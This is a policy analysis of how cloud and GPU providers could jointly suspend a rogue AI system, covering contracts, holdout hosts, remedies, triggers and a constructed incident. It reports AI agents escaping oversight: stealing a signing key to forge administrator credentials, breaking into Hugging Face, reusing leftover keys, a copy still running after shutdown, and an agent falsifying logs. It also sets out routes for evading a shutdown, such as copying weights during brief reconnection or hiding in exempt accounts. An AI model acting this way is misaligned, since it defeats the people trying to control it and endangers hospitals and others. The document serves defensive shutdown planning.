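A provider that stops a dangerous system bears the lost revenue alone. SpaceX could survive a few days without Anthropic's fees, but some GPU clouds depend heavily on one customer. CoreWeave, one of the largest, disclosed in its 2025 listing document that Microsoft had supplied 62% of its 2024 revenue. It had also borrowed billions of dollars against its chips and customer contracts, so losing a large contract could have put its loans at risk.

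A provider that owns part of a model's developer has financial reasons both to resist a shutdown and to join it. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft valued its stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion. If cutting off a model lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, that stake would lose $1.35 billion. But a model that escaped and damaged hospitals would probably cost OpenAI's owners much more, so an investor is more likely to demand stronger proof than to refuse outright.

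A provider that considered only its own money would act if

q × D > R + (1 − q) × W

where q is the probability that the warning is right, D is the damage the provider itself would suffer from hosting a dangerous system, R is the profit it would lose by acting, and W is what it would owe a customer it had wrongly cut off. Suppose R is $1 million and W is $5 million. If the provider is 83% sure, as in the earlier example of a shared payment card, it will act if D is more than about $2.2 million. If it is only 50% sure, D has to be more than $7 million.

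The formula leaves out harm to hospitals and other outsiders unless a law or a lawsuit makes the provider pay for it. The remedies for an unwilling holdout raise D, and better evidence raises q. Contracts already keep W low for many customers.

### How free are hyperscalers to cut off a customer?

AWS's standard customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, lets the company suspend an account immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to the service or any third party, could be fraudulent, or meets one of several other conditions. An agent attacking hospitals would meet the first condition, and a quiet copy that opened its account under an invented name would probably meet the second. Customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts, authorized or not, so a firm could not object that its agent had acted without permission.

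AWS can also close an account for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can do so at once if the problem cannot be fixed, or to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities," so an official's request might be enough without a formal order. Suspension is still the safer first step because investigators would want the customer's data. AWS promises to leave that data in place for 30 days after an ordinary closure, but not when it closes an account for cause.

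If AWS makes a mistake, the agreement rules out claims for lost profits or for the service being unavailable. It caps other claims at what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. If AWS wrongly cut off a company that had rented four machines for a week at a total of $64 an hour, the price Hyperstack paid to run Kimi K3, AWS would owe at most about $10,800. The same clause in a contract the size of Anthropic's with SpaceX would allow claims of up to $15 billion after a full year. The cap does not apply where the law bars a company from limiting its liability, which may include triple damages in an antitrust case.

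Google Cloud's terms give it similar freedom. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, a change in September lets Google end a contract immediately if it decides that a serious breach cannot be fixed. Google previously had to give the customer 30 days to fix it. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* records another change in October that extended the list of forbidden uses to AI agents. This may not cover an agent run on rented chips, because Google defines "AI agent" separately for particular services. The clause that ConductAtlas quotes limits Google's liability to 12 months' fees or $500, whichever is greater.

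These terms matter most for hidden copies and for small firms that have lost control of an agent. A developer that spends billions can negotiate its own contract and might insist on longer notice. But for ordinary accounts, fear of a contract claim is a poor reason for a hyperscaler to delay.

### Doubt, foreign law and other companies' customers

Several reasons for holding out apply to aurologic, a German company that provides data center space and internet connections to hosting companies. The cybersecurity company Recorded Future (2025) identified more than a dozen networks connected through aurologic that appeared to support criminals or hostile governments. One was Aeza, a Russian host used by ransomware gangs and disinformation campaigns.

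In June 2024, journalists from the German nonprofit CORRECTIV showed aurologic's chief executive, Joseph Hofmann, a link to a fake news article that led back to his company. He said this was not definitive proof and that he would act only if the authorities contacted him formally. He added that if he threw everyone out, he would eventually have no sales.

Two months later, Aeza disclosed that the British host DataCamp had ended their contract and that Aeza had turned to aurologic instead. A provider that keeps a customer others have dropped can gain business, and it can charge more as the customer's alternatives disappear. Parler similarly found a small host after AWS suspended Parler's service.

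The United States sanctioned Aeza in July 2025, and Britain sanctioned its UK company in September. That November, about half of the UK company's address blocks still connected to the internet through aurologic. Recorded Future noted that this might not break German law. EU and German rules generally do not require carriers to monitor their customers, and a carrier becomes responsible only when it knows about specific illegal use.

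Aurologic's ordinary complaints procedure would also be dangerous in a shutdown. The company forwards each complaint to the customer and may cut off the address concerned if the problem remains after 24 hours. If the customer were an AI agent, forwarding the complaint would warn it and give it a day to move.

Foreign law can matter even in regions sold under a hyperscaler's own brand. Customers of AWS's Ningxia region in China sign an agreement with a local company, Western Cloud Data, which requires a business license or government ID. This check would make it harder for a hidden copy to open an account there. But if one did, Western Cloud Data would have to decide whether to suspend it, and a US order might not bind that company.

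### The McColo shutdown

McColo kept its servers in San Jose, California, but the people who controlled it were in Moscow, according to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*. Spamhaus, which tracks spammers, had been complaining about McColo for several years. Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009) recounts that McColo's customers included the controllers of six major botnets, networks of infected computers that obey remote commands.

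In November 2008, the *Washington Post* showed McColo's two carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the evidence security researchers had collected. Hurricane Electric cut its connections within an hour of looking into it, according to Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now*. The email security company IronPort saw McColo go offline at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time on November 11.

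Spam fell immediately, but estimates of the drop varied widely. *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (Computerworld, 2008) reported IronPort figures of 190 billion messages a day in October and a rate of 112 billion after the cut-off, a fall of 41%. *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (Krebs, 2008) quoted an IronPort estimate of roughly 66% for Tuesday evening. Spamhaus measured a fall of about 60%, and Google's review of the year, *2008* (2009), put it at 70%.

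Some organizations reported that spam fell by only 5%. Spamhaus suspected that they had counted only the spam that got past their first filters. Clayton's data from a British internet provider showed how much the counting method mattered. One of the provider's filters, which rejected mail to nonexistent addresses, blocked up to 900,000 messages a day before the shutdown and only about 50,000 afterward.

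On Saturday, November 15, McColo came back online when a bandwidth reseller, apparently unaware of the shutdown, connected it to the Swedish carrier Telia, which had equipment in San Jose. Telia received complaints and canceled the connection within hours. In the meantime, thousands of computers in the Rustock botnet had probably switched to a new controller in Russia, according to the security company FireEye, cited in eWeek's *McColo Shutdown Strands Tons of Zombies*. The Computer Crime Research Center repeated speculation that McColo had chosen a weekend so that fewer people would notice.

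Telia was unaware rather than unwilling, and it acted quickly once people complained. Its response would still have been too slow against an AI system. Sending Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 21 minutes, so a system that regained such a connection for three hours could send eight complete copies.

Spam took about four months to return to its old level. The table combines the falls reported in the first days with later figures from Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) and two Google reports, the review of 2008 and *Spam data and trends* (2009). The January figure is calculated from Google's 70% fall and the 156% growth that followed.

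| Time | Spam as a share of its level before the shutdown |
|---|---|
| First days | 30% to 59% |
| After two weeks | Under half (IronPort) or about two-thirds (MessageLabs) |
| January 2009 | About 77% |
| Second half of March 2009 | 100% |

Total spam is a poor guide to what would happen to one AI system, because some of the recovery came from competing botnets. Botnets that had lost little in the shutdown seemed to have taken over the customers of those that were disabled, a researcher told Computerworld in *Spam levels climb as criminals replace crippled botnets*. Srizbi, one of the largest botnets at McColo, had not recovered months later, according to Sophos. Security companies had interfered with the domain names that its infected computers used to look for new instructions. Rustock also had great difficulty recovering, because most of its computers could contact only addresses at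 McColo. The shutdown therefore did lasting damage to systems that lacked a working backup, especially where someone also blocked their attempts to reconnect.

Later shutdowns of criminal hosts reduced spam for less time. Spam recovered in less than a month after the host 3FN went down in 2009, and in two days after another host, Real Host, went down, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Within months of the McColo shutdown, Google suspected that spammers were changing their methods to survive another one. A capable AI system could prepare in the same way if it learned how providers had stopped an earlier system.

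### Criminal hosts that survived sanctions

McColo's successors sell "bulletproof" hosting, meaning they promise to ignore complaints. Governments have recently tried to stop several of them, with limited effect on their customers.

The European Union sanctioned one such host, Stark Industries, on May 20, 2025. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) reports that Stark had begun moving its Russian operations to another company in April. On May 8, Moldovan media reported that Stark's owners were on a leaked draft of the sanctions list. Five days later, Stark's parent company set up a new organization to hold its internet addresses. Nine days after the sanctions took effect, the business became THE.Hosting, under a company in the Netherlands. Customers saw little disruption, and Recorded Future judged the sanctions largely ineffective. The sanctions named a company and two people, so the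 business could stay in the EU by transferring its assets to a company that was not on the list.

Aeza needed even less preparation. Within 24 hours of the US sanctions in July 2025, it began moving its American internet addresses to a Serbian company registered hours after the announcement. Russia had arrested Aeza's two founders that April, but the business kept operating.

In October 2026, US authorities seized the web domain of Virtualine, another bulletproof host. The US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) reports that Virtualine had kept hosting a site that sold sexual images of children after police in three countries warned it. Virtualine also advertised a plan for customers who attracted official attention, under which it would move their servers to an unconnected shell company and switch them back on. When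 the seizure was announced, Virtualine was still hosting a newer site for the same customer. Kapko's *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (2026) reports a caution from the research firm TRM Labs that seizing a domain disrupts how customers find a service but does not prove that they have lost their servers.

These cases probably overstate how hard it would be to pressure a GPU cloud. Bulletproof hosts are built to withstand pressure, and they can move a customer to another cheap server in minutes. A GPU cloud has expensive chips in known buildings, owes money to lenders, and needs respectable customers. However, a new company can take over the contract without moving the machines, which may be enough to evade an order that names the old company.

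### Which remedies could reach an unwilling provider?

The other providers have little direct power over a holdout, so they would have to persuade its suppliers, its customers or a government to act. The times in the table are estimates based partly on the cases above.

| Remedy | Who could use it | How quickly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection | Internet carriers | Within an hour of seeing good evidence | Another carrier may reconnect the provider |
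| Refusing payments | Card companies and banks | Days or weeks | The provider may accept cryptocurrency |
| Withholding chips | Chip makers and governments | Months | Chips already installed keep working |
| Sanctions | Governments | Weeks to prepare, then immediate for companies they bind | The business can move to a new company |
| Liability for hosting | Legislatures and courts | Years to pass a law, which then deters in advance | Providers often cannot see what they host |
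| Contract conditions | Developers, large customers and lenders | Months to negotiate, then minutes to use | They bind only companies that want the contract |
| Common international rules | Governments | Years | One country outside the agreement may be enough |

Disconnection is the only new measure here that could work during an emergency without an earlier contract. It cuts off all the provider's customers, not only the dangerous one. After the McColo shutdown, a member of the North American Network Operators' Group argued that a carrier could more easily defend cutting off a whole host than blocking selected traffic, partly because selective blocking would probably have to be secret. That argument was reasonable for McColo, but a GPU cloud may serve hospitals. Carriers could not realistically disconnect a hyperscaler, which has too many connections and customers. Disconnection also leaves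 the machines running, so the system could continue as soon as the provider found another carrier.

Payment companies have less influence over hosts whose customers pay in cryptocurrency. A Russian drug marketplace accounted for nearly 44% of the direct payments to Virtualine that TRM traced in 2026. A GPU cloud that relied on card payments would be more vulnerable, but the loss would not affect it within two hours. Payment pressure is therefore mainly useful as a threat that providers know about beforehand.

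Chip makers could refuse to sell more chips to a provider that had ignored a valid warning. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes stronger controls, including checks on buyers, tracking chips after their sale and hardware that could shut down large groups of chips remotely. It acknowledges that some of these mechanisms are not ready. The plan targets training runs above a computing threshold, so it might miss a copy that runs on 32 chips. NVIDIA has invested in CoreWeave, so it could face the same conflict of interest as a hyperscaler that owns part of a developer.

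Sanctions reach further than most court orders because companies far from the dispute also obey them. *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, lost her Amazon account, credit card and Microsoft-hosted email after the United States sanctioned her. Similar measures against a foreign GPU cloud could cut it off from American banks, software and chips. But her case also supports Whittaker's warning that governments can use this power against critics. There were also objections when Dutch police seized an Italian internet provider's server at US request (CircleID, *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider's Server at US Request*).

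*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) proposed making cloud providers legally liable for rogue AI systems on their machines, which would give providers a reason to check that those systems were safe. In the formula above, this raises D. If providers were liable for everything they hosted, they might inspect customers' private data or turn away unusual customers. A narrower rule would make a provider liable only for harm that occurred after it had received a credible warning and had time to act. This rule would not cover a provider that nobody had warned, and it would work only if "credible warning" were defined, because otherwise a competitor could use false warnings to frighten providers into dropping a rival.

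Criminal charges could put personal pressure on managers. Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks* reported that a federal grand jury in Ohio had charged three Russians and their hosting services over attacks that caused more than $62 million in losses. The threat is much weaker for managers who stay in a country that will not extradite them.

Contracts could also help with unaware and unreachable providers, because they can require a provider to keep someone on call. The companies a GPU cloud depends on most are in the best position to ask for this. Microsoft, which accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, could have demanded an emergency contact and a deadline for suspending dangerous accounts, including those of other customers. Lenders could add the same conditions to their loans, and developers could add them to their model licenses. Separate demands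 from each buyer would carry less antitrust risk than an agreement among the providers. These conditions would not affect a GPU cloud that sold only to small customers and hosted openly released models.

Common international rules would make it less useful to move a dangerous system abroad. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight of providers will succeed only if many countries adopt it, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. The Stark case suggests that common rules would also have to keep applying to a business after it changes its name or transfers its assets. Recorded Future thought that RIPE NCC, the organization that registers internet addresses in Europe and nearby regions, would also have to intervene, because Stark had used its control of addresses to rebuild under new names. Decentralized compute networks, which pool machines from many independent owners,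 are even harder to bring under such rules because there may be no single company to hold responsible.

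## What would a workable shutdown arrangement contain?

A workable arrangement would settle each step of a shutdown in advance, from the first warning to the return of the customer's machines. Researchers have proposed most of the parts, but mainly for developers and governments rather than cloud providers.

### What would set it off?

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly.

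OpenAI had several warnings about its agents before the July 2026 incident. An internal team noticed problems in late May, but according to *Deviant Machines* (2026), reporting them did not lead to an adequate response. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face.

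*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Under these criteria, some events trigger immediate escalation before anyone has confirmed harm, including model weights leaving a developer's systems without permission and a developer losing control of its model. Existing laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues interpret California's SB 53 as treating stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows.

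Of ten incidents tested against the criteria, five qualified for escalation, two for a milder alert and three for neither. One of the two milder alerts concerned a coding agent that had researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who rejected its code. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or model. An alert may well have been right for such a mild case, but responders might know just as little about a hidden copy when they first find it.

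Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because responders can rarely establish it early. This is another reason to base the trigger on what the system has done.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale from 0 to 5, based on seven warning signs that include deception, self-preservation and acquiring resources without permission. The signs would be useful in a shutdown trigger. The levels mostly describe how common such behavior has become across the industry, so a provider could not sensibly use level 3 as grounds for cutting off a particular customer.

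The standard of evidence should depend on what a shutdown would cost. Acting is worthwhile if

p × H > F

where p is the probability that the warning is right, H is the harm a shutdown would then prevent, and F is the harm the shutdown itself would do to the customer and everyone who depends on it. If H is $100 million and F is $1 million, any probability above 1% is enough. If the same machines run hospital software and F is $50 million, the probability has to be above 50%. One threshold for all customers would therefore be too strict for some and too loose for others.

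### Who can ask, and who decides?

A provider that receives a shutdown request must be able to verify that it is genuine. The usual method is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. This fails if someone steals the key. In July, OpenAI's agents took a signing key from an internal service and used it to forge administrator credentials.

The provider should also call the sender on a number from its own list, and call again before accepting a message that cancels the shutdown. The phone line that O'Brien and colleagues proposed would give officials a way to handle these calls, but existing channels do not yet provide one.

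Someone at each provider needs the authority to act at any hour without first reaching an executive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a useful example. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

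This reverses the burden of proof that applied in June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page. However, the rule applies only to OpenAI and its own work. Pausing an internal test mainly delays research, whereas a cloud provider that followed the same rule would stop someone else's business.

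Gruetzemacher would handle accidents with automatic "circuit breakers", like those that halt share trading during a crash. For a system that resists control, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate steps that need approval at progressively higher levels and stay in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

Providers could combine the two approaches by letting a duty officer suspend an account for two hours and requiring an executive's approval to extend the suspension to 72 hours. A longer suspension could require a court or government order. This would let providers stop a system quickly while making it hard to keep a customer offline without good reason.

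### Whom to call and when to act

The contact list has to include small GPU clouds that the hyperscalers have never dealt with. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking AI chips through their manufacturers and distributors. The resulting records could show which companies belong on the list, but not which customers they serve. Providers could help fill that gap by requiring customers that run AI agents to name their other hosts when they sign up. Honest firms would probably comply, but an agent using an invented name would not disclose its other hosts.

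A provider abroad may grade the danger differently. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes Chinese emergency guidelines that have their own four-level severity scale. A warning that states what the system has done would be easier to use across borders than a severity rating from another country's scale. It would also help if institutions activated crisis protocols without waiting for states to agree, as Chatham House argues they can.

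The providers then have to shut down at nearly the same time. Agreeing on the exact minute would be simplest, but that is also the part of the arrangement that looks most like an agreement under antitrust law. Each provider could instead publish its own response time. If three providers receive a warning together and each takes between 5 and 15 minutes to shut down, the first and last shutdowns will be at most 10 minutes apart. A well-prepared system might need 15 minutes to restart, which leaves a margin of five minutes, but a single slow provider would eliminate it.

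### Keeping evidence and checking that the system has stopped

Investigators would use the data on suspended machines to find out where else the system went. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) notes that cloud logging services already collect the records needed to investigate incidents. One danger is that someone could restart the system from saved weights. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the affected models to restricted storage and removed available copies from their original locations.

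Confirming that a shutdown is complete is hard. OpenAI's staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. On July 29, ten days after the alert that started the investigation, they found another version still running, even though the company was searching only its own computers. A provider can confirm that an account's machines are off, but it cannot rule out a copy of the model at another company.

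Stopping the machines may also leave behind tools that other agents can use. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using key material and code that earlier agents had left. Providers would need to replace passwords and keys as well as shut down the machines.

### Giving the machines back

OpenAI's experience also showed the risk of restoring service too soon. On July 5, it took offline the internal service that agents had compromised. It made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service. After the later shutdown, OpenAI reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume.

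Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until someone has verified that the threat is gone. A cloud provider could restore a firm's payroll and website first and keep the agent's machines frozen. Waiting for verification conflicts with a suspension that lapses after 72 hours, because a dangerous system might be released unless every provider renewed the suspension in time.

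The customer also needs to be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. The AI Kill Switch Act allows five days for answering an appeal, and a wait that long could ruin a small firm. A voluntary arrangement could promise a first review within a day, but a provider facing a lawsuit might be reluctant to admit a mistake.

### A constructed incident, hour by hour

This incident is invented, and its times are estimates. A medical supply company runs a licensed model as a purchasing agent on hyperscalers A and B and on GPU cloud C. The agent has started breaking into hospital billing systems and has falsified the company's logs. It has no accounts elsewhere, so its restart time is two hours. At 1 a.m. on a Saturday, A's security software raises an alert.

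| Step | Without an arrangement | With one | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's staff open the alert | 1:40 | 1:05 | A page instead of a queue |
| A decides the danger is serious enough | 3:10 | 1:35 | A 30-minute limit, instead of a long discussion with a customer whose logs look normal |
| A learns that B and C are also hosts | 4:10 | 1:40 | The customer named them when it signed up |
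| A sends a warning | 5:30 | 1:45 | A's lawyers approved the wording months ago |
| A suspends the account | 5:30 | 2:15 | A waits for the others |
| B suspends the account | 6:30 | 2:15 | B has a duty officer who can check the request |
| C suspends the account | 10:00 | 2:20 | C's engineer gets a page instead of an email |

Without an arrangement, the last suspension comes nine hours after the alert. Nobody acts for the first four and a half hours, and the remaining four and a half, the shut-off gap, are spent waiting for C. The agent can therefore be running elsewhere by 7:30, well before C's engineer reads the email.

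With an arrangement, the whole process takes 80 minutes and the gap is five minutes. Checking for a false alarm takes 30 minutes, and B and C need another 30 to authenticate the warning, search their records and reach their own decisions. At the pace of OpenAI's agents in July, this agent would still take about 220 actions before it stopped, so the arrangement would limit the damage but not prevent it.

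The plan still depends on C's engineer answering. If the page fails, A and B must again choose between waiting and acting without C. If the list is out of date, all three might act on time and still miss a fourth host.

Exercises could replace these estimates with measurements. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises in 2025, in which participants talked through the elements of a loss-of-control incident. The exercises revealed a "knowledge and perception gap" about the consequences. The institute was testing how well policymakers understood the risk, so the result is a poor guide to how fast providers could respond. RAND's Day After AGI exercises simulate a meeting of senior US national security officials, who must recommend a government response to an AI crisis. Providers would learn more from an unannounced test that measured how long each took to confirm it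 had suspended a dummy account.

### Slowing a system down instead of stopping it

Some commercial software can already take milder steps like those in the AI Kill Switch Act. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce product that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. Providers that rent out bare machines have fewer options because they cannot normally see individual requests.

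| Step | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new machines | The system cannot grow on this cloud | Existing copies keep working |
| Slow outgoing traffic | Copying the weights elsewhere takes longer | The system may notice and prepare |
| Cut the network connection | The system cannot attack outsiders or move, and investigators can still examine the running machines | The customer's users lose service |
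| Suspend the account | Everything in it stops, but the provider keeps the data | Unrelated work in the account stops too |
| Terminate and delete | The provider no longer holds a copy | It destroys evidence and may be impossible to reverse |

Milder steps need less evidence. Suppose slowing a system does a tenth as much damage as suspending it and prevents half as much harm. In the hospital example above, the probability needed to justify acting falls from 50% to 10%.

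Slowing traffic can also give a late provider more time. Sending a model the size of Kimi K3 takes 21 minutes at normal speed, but would take about three and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. This does not help if the model is openly released.

A gradual shutdown suits accidents, where the system does not try to escape and staff can see whether each step has helped. Gradual steps may warn a capable adversary, so in that case providers should generally suspend all known accounts at once. If providers are unsure which kind of incident they face, they can reasonably start by refusing requests for new machines, which harms few innocent customers and could look like an ordinary chip shortage.

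### What if the alarm is false and a hospital depends on the customer?

False alarms are certain. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* documentation warns that a flag only means an agent's actions need review, and that monitoring can flag legitimate activity. Suppose providers receive 1,000 serious alerts a year, one of them real, and staff clear 98% of the false ones within 30 minutes. Suspending every unresolved case would still cut off about 20 innocent customers for each dangerous system.

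Alarms with stricter triggers would miss more real cases. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch 20 of 40 simulated attacks in any of their ten trials, and caught only eight every time. The company described this monitoring in a risk report on its older Claude Opus 4.6 model.

A hospital might depend on some of the 20 customers. In the constructed incident, the company's account at B might also schedule oxygen deliveries. DFRLab's *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud* (2023) urged regulators of essential services to treat cloud resilience as a key part of their job. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a shutdown plan must identify which functions have to continue by independent means. The company could therefore keep the oxygen schedule in a separate account and give staff a copy they could use by hand.

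Exempting hospital suppliers altogether would be a mistake, because a capable agent would have a good reason to hide in an exempt account. A better rule would require a second person to approve the suspension and call the hospital as it happens. This would delay the suspension by a few minutes. If the agent were attacking other hospitals, the delay could also harm patients, and no rule written in advance can fully resolve that conflict.

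Gruetzemacher recommends that a broken circuit breaker disconnect the system by default. That would defeat an agent that disabled the breaker, but it would also let anyone who could jam the warning channel cut off a hospital's computing. Providers could limit the default to accounts already under suspicion.

### Could someone turn it against a rival or an unpopular customer?

A hyperscaler could exaggerate a warning about a competitor's model, and a GPU cloud could do the same about a customer that wanted to leave. The best safeguard is for each provider that receives a warning to check the evidence and make its own decision, which also carries the lowest antitrust risk. The provider that sent the warning should not review the customer's appeal, and it should have to compensate the customer if it knew the warning was false. These rules would not help much if the providers receiving the warning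 also competed with the customer and welcomed its shutdown.

Customers with unpopular opinions face a similar danger. A shutdown trigger based on the system's behavior, such as copying itself without permission, would protect them better than one based on whether they seem harmful. It would not protect them from a government that invented the evidence.

Even an honest arrangement would concentrate a great deal of power. Barnett and colleagues concede that their measures for halting dangerous AI would greatly expand international governmental authority, but they argue that regulating such systems after release would require far more invasive measures and might not work. Their argument better supports preparing a narrow emergency power than keeping one permanently in use.

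A British proposal on data centers would give the government shutdown powers. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that these would apply if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones also proposed such powers, calling them a "vital safety net," according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

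Requiring three people to approve a shutdown makes abuse harder but failure more likely, because one person who does not answer can block it. It may be safer to let one person start a short suspension and require several to extend it. Providers could publish how often they use the arrangement, as GIFCT does with its activations, and let outsiders examine the cases afterward.

### What companies could adopt without a new law

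Gruetzemacher thinks that companies and governments could introduce circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, but that preparing the harsher measures would need authorization at the national security level. Similarly, providers can prepare their own staff, systems and contracts, but they cannot force a holdout to take part or protect themselves from every lawsuit.

| Part | What providers could do now | What needs a law or government approval |
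|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Publish their own criteria | A legal definition that binds every provider |
| Request | Exchange keys and phone numbers, and test them | A duty to warn other hosts |
| Decision-maker | Give a duty officer authority to suspend accounts | Power to overrule a provider that refuses |
| Provider list | Share duty contacts and ask customers to name their other hosts | Compulsory registration of GPU clouds |
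| Time for action | Publish individual response times | Antitrust protection for a binding common deadline, for example under section 708 |
| Evidence | Freeze accounts and keep the data | Permission to show customers' stored content to rival clouds |
| Confirmation | Check their own machines and hire outside auditors | Inspection of an unwilling provider |
| Appeal and restoration | Offer a quick review and restart in stages | Protection from lawsuits over honest mistakes |
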